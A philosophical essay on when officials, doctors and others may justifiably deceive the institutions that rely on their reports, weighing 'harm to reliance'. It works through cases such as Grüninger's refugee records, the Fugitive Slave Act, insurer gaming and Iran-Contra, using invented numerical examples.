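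Woodard adds that small and large harms give people the same kind of reason to act. If someone can prevent a harm only by breaking a promise to celebrate a friend's birthday, she has a reason to prevent it, however small it is. The disaster rule describes when that reason outweighs the promise. So an officer who refuses to backdate a form can agree that the undeserved fine is a reason to backdate it.

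Vagueness is a bigger problem in an institution than in Kahn's story, because many agents have a motive to exaggerate what is at stake. The invented figures include 39 mistaken agents who don't believe they face a disaster. Suppose that 25 of them persuade themselves that they do, and that each extra deception causes 12 units of harm and another 4 of lost trust. The total loss would be 400 units, which would leave the disaster rule at −2, slightly worse than the ban.

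An institution can reduce this risk by defining a disaster more precisely, for example as a serious danger to someone's life. Woollard contrasts Kahn's case with the speed limit on a motorway. A precise limit is useful there because many drivers face the same temptation and the police need to treat them consistently, whereas hardly anyone faces Kahn's decision about how many Londoners to save. Officials who fill in the same forms every day are more like the drivers. A precise definition will exclude some cases in which deception would have been justified, but it is still worth adopting if it prevents enough unjustified deceptions.

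### Applying the argument to authorities

Comparing rules gives the officer with the backdated form a reason to be honest that doesn't depend on his own effect on trust. He can't argue that his institution can absorb one more deception, because a rule that allowed everyone in his position to deceive would do harm. On the same basis, the disaster rule permits agents like Grüninger to deceive. Whoever chose that rule has already counted the trust lost under it, so an agent who faces a real disaster should not count that loss again. He should still ask whether the deception might cause a disaster of its own, as the CIA's vaccination campaign in Pakistan risked doing.

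The disaster rule's advantage over a ban depends partly on how often agents face disasters. Suppose only one of the 100 agents faces a disaster, rather than nine, and one other wrongly thinks they do. The correct deception gains 50 units and the mistaken one loses 12. If people fear the exception just as much as before, lost trust still subtracts 40, and the total is −2. A ban might therefore suit an office that issues parking permits, while a border police force in 1938 needed an exception. Hooker looks for one code for everyone, but some rule-consequentialists allow different codes for smaller groups, which would let institutions have different rules about deception.

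The answer also depends on how well agents recognise disasters and how superiors react when they know the rule. Nobody has measured either across a range of institutions. Levine and Schweitzer's experiments are a poor guide because they tested repeated lies by one person, and a rule that allows rare deceptions might have a smaller effect.

Rule-consequentialists generally want moral rules that everybody can know about, including the authority that agents might deceive. As with Bok's test of publicity, a known exception would put the authority on its guard, and many rescues would fail. In the invented example, the disaster rule still does better than the ban if two of the nine rescues succeed, since these gain 100 units, against a loss of 52 from the mistake and the lost trust. The margin would be smaller if failed attempts did harm, for instance by leading the authority to the people the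 agent was trying to protect.

Agents have much less reason to deceive an authority that wants to prevent the disaster, because they can usually just tell it about the danger. They will therefore need the disaster rule mostly when their superiors would cause or allow the harm if they knew the truth, and those superiors have the strongest motive to look for false reports.

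## When an institution does not deserve to be relied on or obeyed

Treating lost trust as a reason not to deceive an institution assumes that people are better off when the institution works well. That is doubtful when superiors would do harm if they knew the truth. A kidnapping gang also loses something when it can no longer believe its lookouts, but nobody would hold that against a lookout who lied to let a victim escape.

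An institution relies on reports to do things such as allocate livers or send refugees back across a border. The value of being able to rely on the reports depends entirely on what the institution does with them. If it uses them to harm people wrongly, weakening that ability protects some of the people it would have harmed.

This goes further than O'Neill's point that trust is valuable only when it is well placed. She asks whether the people who report are trustworthy. Officers who truthfully reported every illegal entry to Bern would have been trustworthy, and Bern would have used their reports to expel people.

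### Deceiving slave-catchers

The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 is a clear case of a law that did not deserve to be obeyed. It let slaveholders reclaim people who had escaped to free states. Aish's *Civil Disobedience* notes that anyone who helped the fugitives risked prosecution, heavy fines and imprisonment. Members of the Underground Railroad, a network that helped people escape to free states and Canada, hid them anyway.

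The philosopher John Rawls usually held that justified lawbreakers act openly and accept their punishment. Edyvane and Kulenovic point out in *Disruptive Disobedience* that he made an exception for what he called conscientious evasion, giving the example of secretly breaking the fugitive slave laws. On their reading, he thought secrecy acceptable where the consequences of breaking a law openly would be too dire. A simpler reason for secrecy is that a family who announced whom they were hiding would have given those people away.

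Suppose a householder in Boston falsely tells a slave-catcher that nobody is in her attic, and a deputy marshal falsely reports to his superiors that he searched the house and found it empty. The slave-catcher had little reason to believe the householder, but the marshal's office relies on its deputy. If the office finds out, it will have to send two men to each search or search houses again, which makes returning people to slavery slower and more expensive. That is harm to reliance as this discussion has defined it, but it is hard to name anyone who suffers from it except slaveholders and the people working for them. Precedent harm changes in the same way, since other deputies who followed his example would also be saving people.

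It still matters who bears the burden. Lai argues in *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience* that an act is easier to justify as proportionate when its burdens fall on those more responsible for the wrong. The extra searches take up the marshal's office's time and money, and that office ought to bear the burden. But if the householder sends the slave-catcher to another house where a Black family lives, she shifts the danger to people who have done nothing wrong. Lai also mentions the crowd that tried in 1854 to free Anthony Burns, a Baptist preacher who had escaped from slavery. A guard died in the attempt. Deception often does less immediate harm than other ways of stopping an injustice, and we can miss this advantage if we count only the lost trust.

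Even here, some lies would have been unwise. *Resistance Lawyering* describes abolitionist lawyers who thought the system unjust and illegitimate, but used the Act's own limited procedures to obstruct it. They openly wanted their clients to stay free, but presumably they also needed judges to believe what they said in court. A lawyer whom a judge caught inventing evidence might have saved one client but lost later ones because judges no longer believed the lawyer.

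### Delmas's duty to resist and Brennan's moral parity

Most people would accept the deputy's lie. Candice Delmas's *A Duty to Resist* (2018) and a book Jason Brennan published the same year give general arguments that also cover less obvious cases.

Delmas starts from four reasons philosophers have given for obeying the law: a natural duty to support just institutions, fairness to others who are doing their share in a fair scheme, a Samaritan duty to rescue people in peril, and the obligations of belonging to a political community. She argues that under unjust conditions each of these reasons also supports a duty to resist, sometimes by breaking the law. For example, some philosophers say that the state rescues everyone from the dangers of life without law, and that each person contributes to the rescue by obeying. If the state then forbids people to help migrants in mortal danger, the Samaritan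 duty that supported obedience becomes a reason to disobey.

She calls lawbreaking civil when it is public, non-violent and respectful, and the lawbreakers don't try to escape the authorities. Uncivil disobedience lacks at least one of these features. She thinks it can also be justified, and even required. Her examples in *Uncivil disobedience in an uncivil society* include activists who used deception and force against a slave patrol, and people who secretly shelter unauthorised migrants. In NUPR's *All About Incivility* (2019), an interview with a student magazine, she says she wanted her argument to convince even readers who think the United States is nearly just. The argument could therefore apply to the Swiss government of 1938, which was not a tyranny.

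By the same reasoning, if an official owes his superiors the truth because he ought to support just institutions, that reason does not apply when a true report would help them commit an injustice. He may still have other reasons to tell the truth, such as a promise or the effect on colleagues, and Delmas accepts that stronger considerations can outweigh the duty to resist. She also holds that resisters need a worthwhile cause and means reasonably related to it, and should protect people's fundamental interests in life and bodily integrity. She condemns the Ku Klux Klan's terror, though she accepts that its members acted on principle.

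Brennan argues more directly for a permission to deceive in *When All Else Fails*. According to Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), he thinks people have the same right to defend themselves or others against agents of the state as against private people. Simone Sepe, reviewing *When All Else Fails*, breaks this into two claims. The first is that officials have no special immunity from being lied to, sabotaged or attacked in defence of oneself or others. The second, called moral parity, is that the same conditions apply to defence against officials as against anyone else. So if a householder may lie to a kidnapper, she may also lie to a marshal who has a warrant and will do the same thing to the same victim.

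Brennan's view extends well beyond marshals. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When All Else Fails* reports that he would let a politician lie to voters if that were necessary to win office and then prevent unjust policies, and would let a judge deliberately misinterpret a law for similar reasons. According to Reason, an American libertarian magazine, he also thinks people may join a government bureaucracy to sabotage some of its operations.

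Moral parity, the claim that officials have no special immunity, is persuasive as a claim about rights, but it does not show that deceiving a marshal has the same effects as deceiving a kidnapper. Nobody else depends on a kidnapper trusting his friends, whereas a government department or a private hospital usually has other work that depends on its staff's reports. Someone could therefore accept moral parity and still count the damage to that other work, as long as he counted it for the hospital too.

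The lying politician is a much harder case than the lying householder because voters use what candidates tell them to decide about everything a government does, and most of them are not committing the injustice the politician wants to prevent.

### Disorder and bad precedent

One common objection to disobedience is that it sets a bad example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* replies, much as Patricia Harris of the violence commission did, that this claim needs evidence and that more disobedience would not necessarily be bad.

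Delmas answers the related charge that uncivil tactics backfire. She says that critics who cite social science have mostly relied on studies of violent protest, and covert acts need not be violent. A secret informant known as Deep Throat helped the press investigate Watergate, and this did not make Americans sympathise with President Nixon. Many resisters, such as people who hide migrants to keep them safe, are also not trying to persuade anyone, she adds. She suspects that the belief in a backfire is partly self-fulfilling, since people may avoid a movement they expect others to reject.

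These are good answers to the charge that covert resistance loses public support, but they don't address trust within institutions as well. The public may admire an official who falsified records while his superiors stop believing every other official in his office. Delmas could better reply, as in the case of the Fugitive Slave Act, that this loss of trust matters only if the superiors were using the records for something worthwhile.

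Brennan (2019), in *Simone Sepe on When All Else Fails*, quotes and rejects a different objection to his view. Sepe thinks Brennan dismisses government legitimacy too quickly and underestimates the coordination problems that would follow if people acted on his view. Institutions help people who disagree about justice to live under the same rules. Imagine two clerks in one visa office who each think the policy unjust, one because it admits too few people and the other because it admits too many. If both falsify files, applicants' chances depend on whose desk they reach. The office then has no policy, and neither clerk gets the one he wants. Sepe grants that his criticism loses its force against brutal dictatorships. The coordination the Fugitive Slave Act achieved was not worth preserving either. The objection has most force in ordinary offices where reasonable people disagree about the rules.

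### Good work, bad judgment and spreading distrust

An institution that commits an injustice usually does useful things as well. The United States government that returned fugitives also delivered letters, and the St Gallen police investigated burglaries while they were turning refugees back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Jubb criticises theories that treat a whole political order as either legitimate or illegitimate. He proposes to "disaggregate" authority by asking separately about each kind a government may have or lack. A government may, for example, have a democratic mandate but fail to protect everyone's basic liberties. If Jubb is right, a deceiver can't ignore harm to reliance just because the institution is unjust. He has to say which of its activities are unjust and whether his deception will affect the others.

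The deceiver may also be wrong about the injustice. Delmas mentions that officials and civilians in the segregated South resisted racial integration, a just policy they thought unjust. Such officials could have used much of her argument. Michael Sevel (2022), reviewing her book *A Duty to Resist*, complains that her confidence about particular cases rests on an idea she takes from the economist Amartya Sen, that it is easier to identify injustice than to say what justice is. Sevel sees little reason to accept this as a general principle. A commenter on the academic blog Crooked Timber argued that everyone believes their own conception of justice is correct, so a licence for people with the correct conception is in effect a licence for everyone.

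This does not settle who is justified, and neither did Burke Marshall's comparison of King with Barnett. But precedent harm depends on how many people will believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are in the deputy's position. Being right therefore justifies the deputy's own lie, but it does not make his imitators' lies harmless.

People who obey also misjudge. Officers who returned fugitives presumably thought they were doing their duty, and their mistake cost people their freedom. Fallible deceivers should be compared with fallible officials who carry out orders, but critics of deception sometimes compare them with an institution that never errs. A review quoted by Brennan's publisher says he replies at length to the objection from "dangerous misapplication". Moral parity suggests one reply, since people also misjudge when they defend themselves against private attackers, and we don't conclude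 from this that self-defence is always wrong.

Delmas expects resisters to inform themselves, reflect critically and talk to others before they act. The review of *A Duty to Resist* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls these burdens heavy. They are heaviest for an official who is keeping a secret alone and can't easily talk to anyone about it.

Distrust also spreads to institutions that have done nothing wrong, as it did to honest vaccinators in Pakistan. The risk is smaller when people can easily tell the institutions apart, as in Boston, where few people would have stopped believing doctors because a deputy marshal had lied about an attic. It is larger when the deceiver uses a role that many honest people share, such as nursing.

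Finally, an unjust institution that stops trusting the reports it receives may act more harshly rather than do less. Slave-catchers who no longer believed what people told them at the door could force their way in. If Bern had decided that St Gallen's dates were worthless, it could have treated every refugee in the canton as an illegal arrival. The deceiver needs to consider both whether the institution would lose the information and how it would act without it.

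### Doctors who misreport to insurers

Health insurers in the United States are a mixed case. They pay for most of the care their members need and have to refuse some claims to stay affordable, but they also refuse care that patients need. An insurer can't examine the patient, so it depends on the diagnosis that the doctor reports. Advisory Board's *Should doctors lie to insurers on behalf of patients* (2013) describes the dilemma of a doctor whose patient needs a test or drug that the insurer will cover only for a particular diagnosis. The doctor can falsely report that diagnosis, which bioethicists call gaming the system.

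MDLinx's *When is it ethically acceptable to lie to your patient?* describes a study in JAMA Internal Medicine which found that some physicians lie to those who pay for care, especially Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and managed care plans, which control costs by restricting what they cover. The doctors were willing to lie to get care they thought necessary without a lengthy appeal. The researchers suggested that "deception may be a symptom of a flawed system", in which doctors have to apply financial rules that conflict with their obligation to patients.

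Like Grüninger, the doctor answers to two parties, an insurer that relies on him for facts and a patient who relies on him for help. If we count only immediate harm, the lie seems easy to defend, because a sick person gets treatment and a large company pays for it.

In *Why Physicians Ought to Lie for Their Patients* (American Journal of Bioethics, 2012), the bioethicists Tavaglione and Hurst argue that gaming is sometimes a doctor's duty. They say medicine has an internal morality, a set of standards that come from the purpose of the practice itself. Those standards require doctors to benefit their patients, and under specific circumstances a doctor can do so only by gaming. They reject three usual objections, that gaming may hurt the patient, that it may hurt other patients, and that it violates contractual and distributive justice. They say these objections commit the "idealistic fallacy"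 of judging conduct in a non-ideal world by ideal standards.

Their reply is strongest on justice. Someone who says that a false claim takes an unfair share of a common fund assumes that the insurer distributes the fund fairly. If the insurer refuses necessary care to increase its profits, there was no fair distribution for the doctor to upset. Likewise, the contract was not fair if the patient had no real choice of insurer and no way of knowing what the policy excluded.

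But the other two objections are mostly predictions, and they are no less likely to come true in an imperfect world. A false diagnosis can stay in the patient's records. The next doctor who reads it may prescribe a drug for a disease the patient doesn't have, or miss the real one. The patient may also have trouble explaining the diagnosis to a future insurer. Poor communication and overworked staff in hospitals, both features of an imperfect world, make such accidents more likely.

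The effect on other patients depends on who pays. If a private insurer has been keeping the money as profit, its owners may bear most of the cost at first, although it can raise premiums later. If a public programme has a fixed budget, the money has to come from other care. Medicaid's patients are poor, so a doctor who lies to Medicaid for one of them may be taking treatment from another poor patient. The harm is similar to that in the German transplant scandal but weaker, because money is easier to replace than a liver and an insurer may have some to spare.

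Other patients also lose if the insurer stops believing doctors. Suppose it notices that a diagnosis has become suspiciously common and begins to demand test results before it will pay. Patients who really have the disease suffer first, because they have to wait while the insurer checks. Their doctors, who have never lied, have to fill in more forms. The insurer's bad behavior is a weak reason to dismiss these losses, since almost none of them fall on the insurer.

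Gaming a bad rule can also help keep it in place. If doctors misreport diagnoses to get round a restriction on a drug, the insurer's records will make it look as if patients with the right diagnosis received the drug and few others needed it. Appeals take time and often fail, but they leave evidence of how often the rule denies necessary care, which a regulator or journalist could use. A doctor who always lies deprives reformers of this evidence, but if a patient gets worse during an appeal, the patient suffers for the sake of that evidence.

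According to Advisory Board, medical ethicists say that doctors should not lie to patients but disagree about lying to third parties who stand between a patient and treatment. These cases are harder to separate than that, because a patient who watches the doctor invent a diagnosis learns both that the doctor is on his side and that the doctor will say false things for a good cause. Levine and Schweitzer's experiments also showed that people can trust a kind liar without believing him, and patients need to both trust and believe their doctor.

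*Why Physicians Ought to Lie for Their Patients* is therefore more convincing about rare cases than its title suggests. If the patient will be seriously harmed before an appeal can succeed, the immediate benefit of lying is large and honest means have failed. A lie that only saves the doctor an afternoon of paperwork does not meet the test of necessity, even if the patient needs the drug.

### Institution, task and channel

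The cases suggest that how much harm to reliance counts should depend on three things. The first is what the institution would do with a true report. The second is whether other work depends on the kind of report the agent falsifies. The third is the rest of the institution's work, which may suffer a little if its superiors become warier in general.

In an invented example, an institution's unjust task does 100 units of harm a year, its useful work is worth 100 units, and everything else it does is worth 400. An exposed deception reduces all activity that depends on the falsified kind of report by 20 per cent, and all other activity by 2 per cent. The useful work depends on the same kind of report as the unjust task in the first case, and on a different kind in the second.

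| Work | Worth per year | Effect if the useful work uses the same reports | Effect if it uses different reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjust task | −100 | +20 | +20 |
| Useful work | +100 | −20 | −2 |
| Everything else | +400 | −8 | −8 |
| **Total effect of lost reliance** | | **−8** | **+10** |

The unjust task is equally bad in both cases, but lost reliance is a harm in one and a gain in the other. If the institution's other work were also harmful, at −400 instead of +400, the total would be a gain of 8 even with shared reports. So the more unjust an institution is overall, the less the channel matters.

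The deceiver might also be wrong about the task. Suppose that if he is wrong, the task does 100 units of good, so disrupting it loses 20 units instead of gaining 20. With separate reports, the other losses come to 10 units, and he must be at least 75 per cent sure that the task is unjust for the expected gain from disrupting it to cover them, since 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 20 = 10. With shared reports, the other losses come to 28 units, which is more than the 20 units he could expect to gain even if he were certain.

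These totals cover only the effect on reliance, so a deception that saves someone's life may be proportionate even though lost reliance counts against it. The agent should still multiply the total by the chance of exposure. The gain in the example also depends on the institution responding to distrust by doing less of its unjust work, but it may instead do that work more brutally. Deceivers also tend to overrate their causes. A sensible rule is to count the disruption of an unjust task as zero unless there is good evidence that the institution would do less of it. In the example with separate reports, this rule turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 10.

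The deputy marshal can almost entirely ignore the harm his lie would do to people's reliance on reports like his. He knows that the task is unjust, and hardly any other work depends on reports about whether fugitives are hiding in attics. The harm would count if a lawyer lied in court under the same Act, because the judge might become more sceptical of evidence that would have freed the next fugitive.

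Grüninger's case is closer to the deputy's than to the lawyer's. Bern used entry dates mainly to decide whom to expel. Officials might also have used the totals to plan relief, so keeping them artificially level counts somewhat against him. His burglary reports went through a different channel, and any doubt his deception cast on them would count fully as harm to trust.

Doctors who misreport to insurers should give harm to reliance nearly full weight. An insurer uses the same diagnoses to refuse necessary care, to pay for most of the care its members receive and to detect fraud. Some of its refusals are reasonable, and a doctor who knows one patient well may struggle to tell which. A doctor who is going to deceive an insurer anyway can at least do it where the fewest other people will rely on the information. Exaggerating a patient's pain in a letter that only the insurer will read is still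 a lie, and it may make the insurer warier of other doctors' letters. But it doesn't put a false diagnosis in the medical record, where the next doctor will believe it.

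## Whether harm to reliance should outweigh other harms

A doctor who gives an insurer an invented diagnosis can weigh the harm to other patients against the benefit to his own. Because he makes that decision himself each time, the people who depend on his reports may want more protection. They could ask for a rule that gives harm to reliance extra weight, beyond its size in the particular case, or even a rule that nothing may outweigh it.

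### Four roles for the same harm

In the mildest version, the agent estimates the harm to reliance, adds it to the other harms and compares the total with the good he expects to do. A stronger version treats harm to reliance as a presumption against deception, so a small net gain is not enough and the agent must be preventing a grave harm. Bok's principle of veracity and the disaster rule both work roughly like this.

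If harm to reliance acts as a veto, it rules out all deception within certain roles or channels, and the agent weighs harms as usual elsewhere. A channel is a recognised way of passing on one kind of report, such as testimony under oath. Absolute priority is the strongest view, since no amount of other good could then justify any harm to reliance in any channel.

| Role | Backdated form with a small net gain | Grüninger's false entry dates |
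|---|---|---|
| One entry among others | Allows it | Allows them |
| Presumption | Forbids it | Allows them |
| Veto in certain channels | Forbids it if the veto covers traffic records | Forbids them if the veto covers entry records |
| Absolute priority | Forbids it | Forbids them |

The presumption and the veto both forbid some deceptions that would do more good than harm, so anyone who proposes either one has to explain why agents should pass up that good.

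### North's lives and lies

The Iran-Contra affair is a useful test because Oliver North claimed to have weighed his deceptions. In the early 1980s the United States armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Congress cut off money for their military operations in October 1984, but President Ronald Reagan still wanted to keep the contras going. North was a Marine lieutenant colonel who worked for the National Security Council, a White House advisory body, and he ran a secret operation to supply them.

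According to the U.S. Congress's *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the President, his national security adviser and the National Security Council's staff secretly raised $34 million from other countries. From the summer of 1985, the administration also approved secret missile sales to Iran, hoping to free seven Americans held by kidnappers in Lebanon. Oliver North, a member of the council's staff, spent part of the profit on the contras.

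Newspapers reported on North's work with the contras that summer. In September, Lee Hamilton, chair of the House Intelligence Committee, asked the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, whether the stories were true. Joel Brinkley describes the meeting in his introduction to U.S. Congress' *Report of the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1988). The committee asked in several ways, and McFarlane denied everything. Hamilton answered, "I for one am willing to take you at your word", and the committee dropped its inquiry. North gave the committee similar assurances in 1986. Nobody told it about the missiles, although the law required the administration to report covert operations.

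In July 1987 North told the joint congressional committees investigating the affair that officials had to weigh lives against lies. In the exchange, broadcast on The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour, he admitted that lying was not right. The only burden he mentioned was on the liar: "lying does not come easy to me".

The hostages' lives need to be considered separately from the contras', because most of the false statements to Congress before November 1986 concerned the contras and had nothing to do with the hostages. North said he had misled Congress partly to stop it from shutting off help for the contras. Congress and the President disagreed about whether shutting it off would have been a harm. Congress did restore full military aid in October 1986, so a supporter could say that the lies sustained the contras until Congress changed its position. But members had debated the matter for two years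 while officials misinformed them about what the administration was already doing.

The hostages' lives count in favour of concealing the missile sales. Iran received about 2,000 anti-tank missiles, and the kidnappers released three Americans. The investigating committees thought Congress would probably have objected if it had known, so the three men may have been released only because the sales were concealed. North also said he feared leaks would endanger hostages, but the committees found no evidence that they would. The hostages were valuable to their captors only while alive, and the administration had shared the secret with an Iranian go-between who had failed several CIA lie-detector tests.

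The concealment also fails the test of necessity. In extraordinary circumstances the law allowed the President to limit advance notice to eight members of Congress. Officials who did not want to answer a question could claim a privilege and let the two branches argue about it. Refusing to answer probably would have raised suspicion, and North might have objected that it would have given the secret away, but Congress was asking, and it was entitled to decide whether to fund the war.

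North also left out several harms. When Hamilton learned what McFarlane had concealed, he was helping to lead an inquiry that had nearly 100 staff and the power to compel evidence. It heard 28 public witnesses and took almost 11 months, though it also covered the missile sales. Officials who were not lying lost credibility too. Langhorne Motley, an assistant secretary of state, assured Congress that the administration was not asking other countries for money. His colleagues had hidden the contributions from him. According to the committees, Congress had written its restrictions on aid to the contras "in the language of trust", expecting officials to apply them in good faith. After a deception like this, legislators have a reason to write longer laws with fewer gaps.

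There is also some evidence of precedent harm. North's secretary, who shredded and altered documents, told the committees that "sometimes you have to go above the written law", a view she had presumably learned in the office. In the television interview *Sissela Bok*, the journalist Bill Moyers asked Bok about North's popularity. She said that North's admirers had identified with the liar and forgotten the people he lied to, and had not asked what would happen if somebody lied to them next time.

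Not all the damage should be counted against the lies. Reagan's approval rating fell steeply in December 1986, but Brinkley thinks selling weapons to Iran's leaders would have caused that even without the lies. The committee members who sympathised with North also had a point about leaks. Their dissent, published by the National Security Archive, described a "legitimate frustration" with Congress and a "compassionate but disproportionate concern" for the hostages. Senator Orrin Hatch, one of North's defenders, said a member of his own committee had leaked a secret document of about 150 pages, but he still thought lying to Congress was never justified.

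North's deception is therefore disproportionate even if harm to reliance is weighed as one harm among others, and it also fails the test of necessity. The reason for considering a special rank for that harm comes from the testimony of one of the people he and his superiors deceived.

### The argument for dominance

George Shultz, the Secretary of State, had opposed the missile sales. In May 1986 McFarlane's successor, John Poindexter, told him the initiative was over, just as McFarlane was setting out for Tehran with missile parts. Shultz complained less about how he had been treated than about how the President had been. In excerpts in the Los Angeles Times' *The Iran-Contra Hearings*, he says that Reagan's judgment was excellent when he had the right information, but that Reagan's advisers were not giving it to him. The Daniel K. Inouye Institute (1987) has published a closing statement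 from the hearings that quotes Shultz as saying "trust is the coin of the realm".

Shultz's complaint suggests that reliable reports differ from most other goods, because a government needs them to judge everything else. Someone who wanted to give harm to reliance priority could build on this as follows:

1. The institution cannot check what its agents tell it.
2. A great deal depends on its being able to act on their reports.
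3. A body that has been deceived cannot correct the deceiver's mistakes.
4. Once an institution stops relying on its agents, it is slow to start again.
5. So harm to reliance should outweigh the other harms that a deception might prevent.

Hamilton's experience seems to support the first premise. He told Brinkley he had little choice but to believe McFarlane, and asked, "What can you do when they are so willing to lie?" But his later inquiry did check, successfully. Many other people already knew about North's operation, including, according to North's testimony, the press in Nicaragua, Cuba and the Soviet Union. Hamilton's experience therefore supports only the weaker premise that he could not check easily, or without accusing the President's adviser of lying. How far that premise holds in other cases varies a good deal. A care-home director can send someone to visit, while an intelligence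 service with one informant may have no second source at all.

Shultz's own testimony shows that even a full inquiry still relies on people's word. The committees regarded him as one of the few candid witnesses, but several years later the Independent Counsel, the prosecutor who investigated the affair, obtained handwritten notes suggesting that central parts of his testimony were incorrect.

The second premise is true of Congress, which controls public money and has the sole power to declare war. But it concerns the value of reliance as a whole, and a single deception seldom destroys all of it. A city's water supply matters more than any one house, but firefighters still use some of the water to save a house. The premise supports giving each loss of reliance great weight only if the loss is large or little reliance is left. It also assumes that the institution uses the reports for something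 worth doing.

The third premise is the most persuasive, and it holds even if nobody discovers the deception. North's operation went wrong in ways that an informed critic might have caught. He believed the profits from Iran were going to the contras. Counsel for the committees put the contras' share at about $4 million and said some $8 million had stayed with North's private partners. North said this surprised him and he still did not understand it. The State Department also raised $10 million from Brunei for what it thought was humanitarian aid. North supplied the number of an account that paid for weapons, but he or his secretary reversed two digits, and the money went to a Swiss businessman.

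An earlier scheme followed the same pattern. Two drug enforcement agents had a source who offered to ransom the hostages. The CIA called the source's evidence unacceptable and refused to pay, and the agents then asked to report directly to the council's staff. North gave one agent's brother $200,000 from a private donor to pass on, but the payment freed no hostages.

Still, being open to correction helps only when the correction is good. Suppose an agent makes 100 plans and is right about 70 of them. Each good plan does 10 units of good and each bad one does 10 of harm, so if he acts in secret the total is 700 − 300 = 400 units. If he reports his plans truthfully, his institution stops 24 of the 30 bad ones but also 14 of the 70 good ones. The total is then 560 − 60 = 500 units, so secrecy does worse by 100. If the institution stopped 42 good plans instead, the total would be 280 − 60 = 220,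 and secrecy would do better by 180. The totals are equal when it stops 24 good plans. Congress has a fair claim to prevent more harm than good when it stops plans, but the Swiss federal police in 1938 had no such claim on the question of refugees from Austria.

The fourth premise has some support. The surveillance court kept the FBI reporting on its reforms for more than four years, and people who had heard a lie in Schweitzer and colleagues' trust game were still wary several rounds later. In Pakistan, however, vaccination partly recovered among children born about a year after the news broke. Slow recovery is also a harm that somebody could estimate, for example as four years of extra paperwork. Death is permanent, so a defender who gives priority to what cannot be restored should usually put lives first.

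Even if all four premises hold, they do not establish that harm to reliance has absolute priority over other harms. They give an institution good reason to treat deception by its agents as a serious harm, and in some channels a very serious one. A defender of absolute priority would have to show that no other harm, however great, could outweigh the harm to reliance.

### A veto that works

The law of war forbids one kind of deception whatever the benefit. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, bans killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law entitles him to protection or obliges him to give it, with the intent to betray that belief. Examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.

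The same article expressly permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and false information. An army may therefore mislead its enemy about its position, strength and plans, but it may not wave a white flag and then open fire, even if doing so would end the battle sooner and save lives on both sides.

If soldiers expected white flags to be false, they would shoot people who were really surrendering. A soldier who sees a flag cannot check it without risking his life, so the first premise of the argument for dominance holds almost perfectly here. The deception would harm people who surrendered later, including some from the deceiver's own side.

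The ban is also narrower than it looks. Article 37 covers only perfidy that kills, injures or captures, so a soldier who pretends to be dead to crawl away later does not break it. Article 38 separately prohibits misuse of the red cross emblem and the flag of truce. The drafters protected a few signals and left soldiers free to deceive one another about nearly everything else.

Other channels deserve a veto to the extent that they share these features. The channel's boundary has to be clear, so that people know when they have entered it. Someone who doesn't want to tell the truth needs an honest alternative, as a soldier who won't surrender can keep fighting. And the channel should serve the people its reports affect, or at least treat them fairly.

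| Channel | Clear boundary? | Honest way out? | Serves the people it affects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White flag | Yes | Keep fighting | Yes, on both sides |
| Sworn testimony in a fair court | Yes, the oath | Sometimes, by claiming a privilege | Yes |
| Answers to a congressional committee | Mostly | Claim a privilege and argue about it | Mostly |
| Refugees' entry dates in St Gallen, 1938 | Yes | None that protected the refugees | No |

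The argument for giving harm to reliance extra weight applies well to sworn testimony. A court can question a witness, so it relies less on trust than a soldier who sees a white flag, but its verdict may still depend on one person's account of what happened. The witness knows from the oath that ordinary tact and discretion no longer apply. He can often refuse to answer, and a fair court also protects him when he needs others to testify truthfully.

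North seems to have accepted a veto of this kind. After admitting that he had misled Congress, he said, "I am under oath, and I was not then." The committees disagreed with him about where the protected channel began. They pointed out that knowingly lying to Congress is a serious crime under American law even without an oath, and argued that the two branches cannot work together if legislators can believe only sworn statements. They also stressed that officials may refuse to answer but may not answer falsely. The committees seem right, because Hamilton's inquiry was official and McFarlane knew that the committee would act on what he said.

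The distinction between ruses and perfidy also answers North's remark that covert operations depend on deception. An intelligence officer can deceive a hostile government and still tell the truth to the committee that oversees him, much as a general can send out decoys and still respect a white flag. John Nields, counsel to the House committee, took up the remark with North on 7 July (Los Angeles Times, *The Iran-Contra Hearings*, 1987). North agreed that covert operations are meant to be secret from the country's enemies, and Nields then asked whether these operations had been meant to be secret from the American people.

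A veto sometimes gives the wrong answer. A commander who faked a surrender might save more lives than were lost as a result, even counting soldiers killed later because the enemy didn't believe their surrenders. People who support the ban on fake surrenders accept this because commanders in battle are bad at judging such cases, and because a white flag would protect nobody if the ban had exceptions. The argument for a veto gets weaker as the veto covers more kinds of communication. A veto on every false statement to any official would be hard to defend, because it would rule out deception in far too many cases where people have no other protection.

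### The case against absolute priority

If harm to reliance always outweighed other harms, Grüninger would have had to record the true dates and let Bern expel the refugees. Many people will reject the principle for that reason. A defender can reply that the priority belongs only to institutions that deserve it, and that Bern's aliens police no longer did. This answers the example, but the priority is no longer absolute. Someone has to decide which institutions deserve it, and most do some good work and some bad.

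The committees came close to giving harm to reliance absolute priority, rejecting "any notion that worthy ends justify violations of law by Government officials". They were writing about officials who had other options. The President could have vetoed the restrictions, challenged them openly or asked Congress again for the money. Shultz argued against the missile sales in meetings with the President. He denied that a threat to resign could have stopped them, so honest dissent does not always work. But when it failed in Washington, the result was usually that an elected government did something unwise. If Grüninger had resigned in protest, another policeman would probably have turned the refugees back at the Rhine.

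The view that no amount of other good can outweigh any harm to reliance is also hard to defend in ordinary cases. A hospital clerk can always make a report slightly more reliable by checking it once more, so on this view she would have to keep checking while patients waited for treatment. Institutions already trade reliability for other goods when they accept a few errors to get reports out on time, and few people think this immoral.

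The defender could answer that the priority applies only to deliberate deception, and the clerk's errors are honest. That distinction is reasonable, but it changes the argument, because a false report does the same damage to the next decision whether the clerk lied or misread a number, and an institution that discovers many errors will stop relying on her either way. If only lies must be avoided whatever the consequences, the objection is to lying itself, as it was for Kant. Someone may hold that view, but the size of the harm to reliance no longer supports it.

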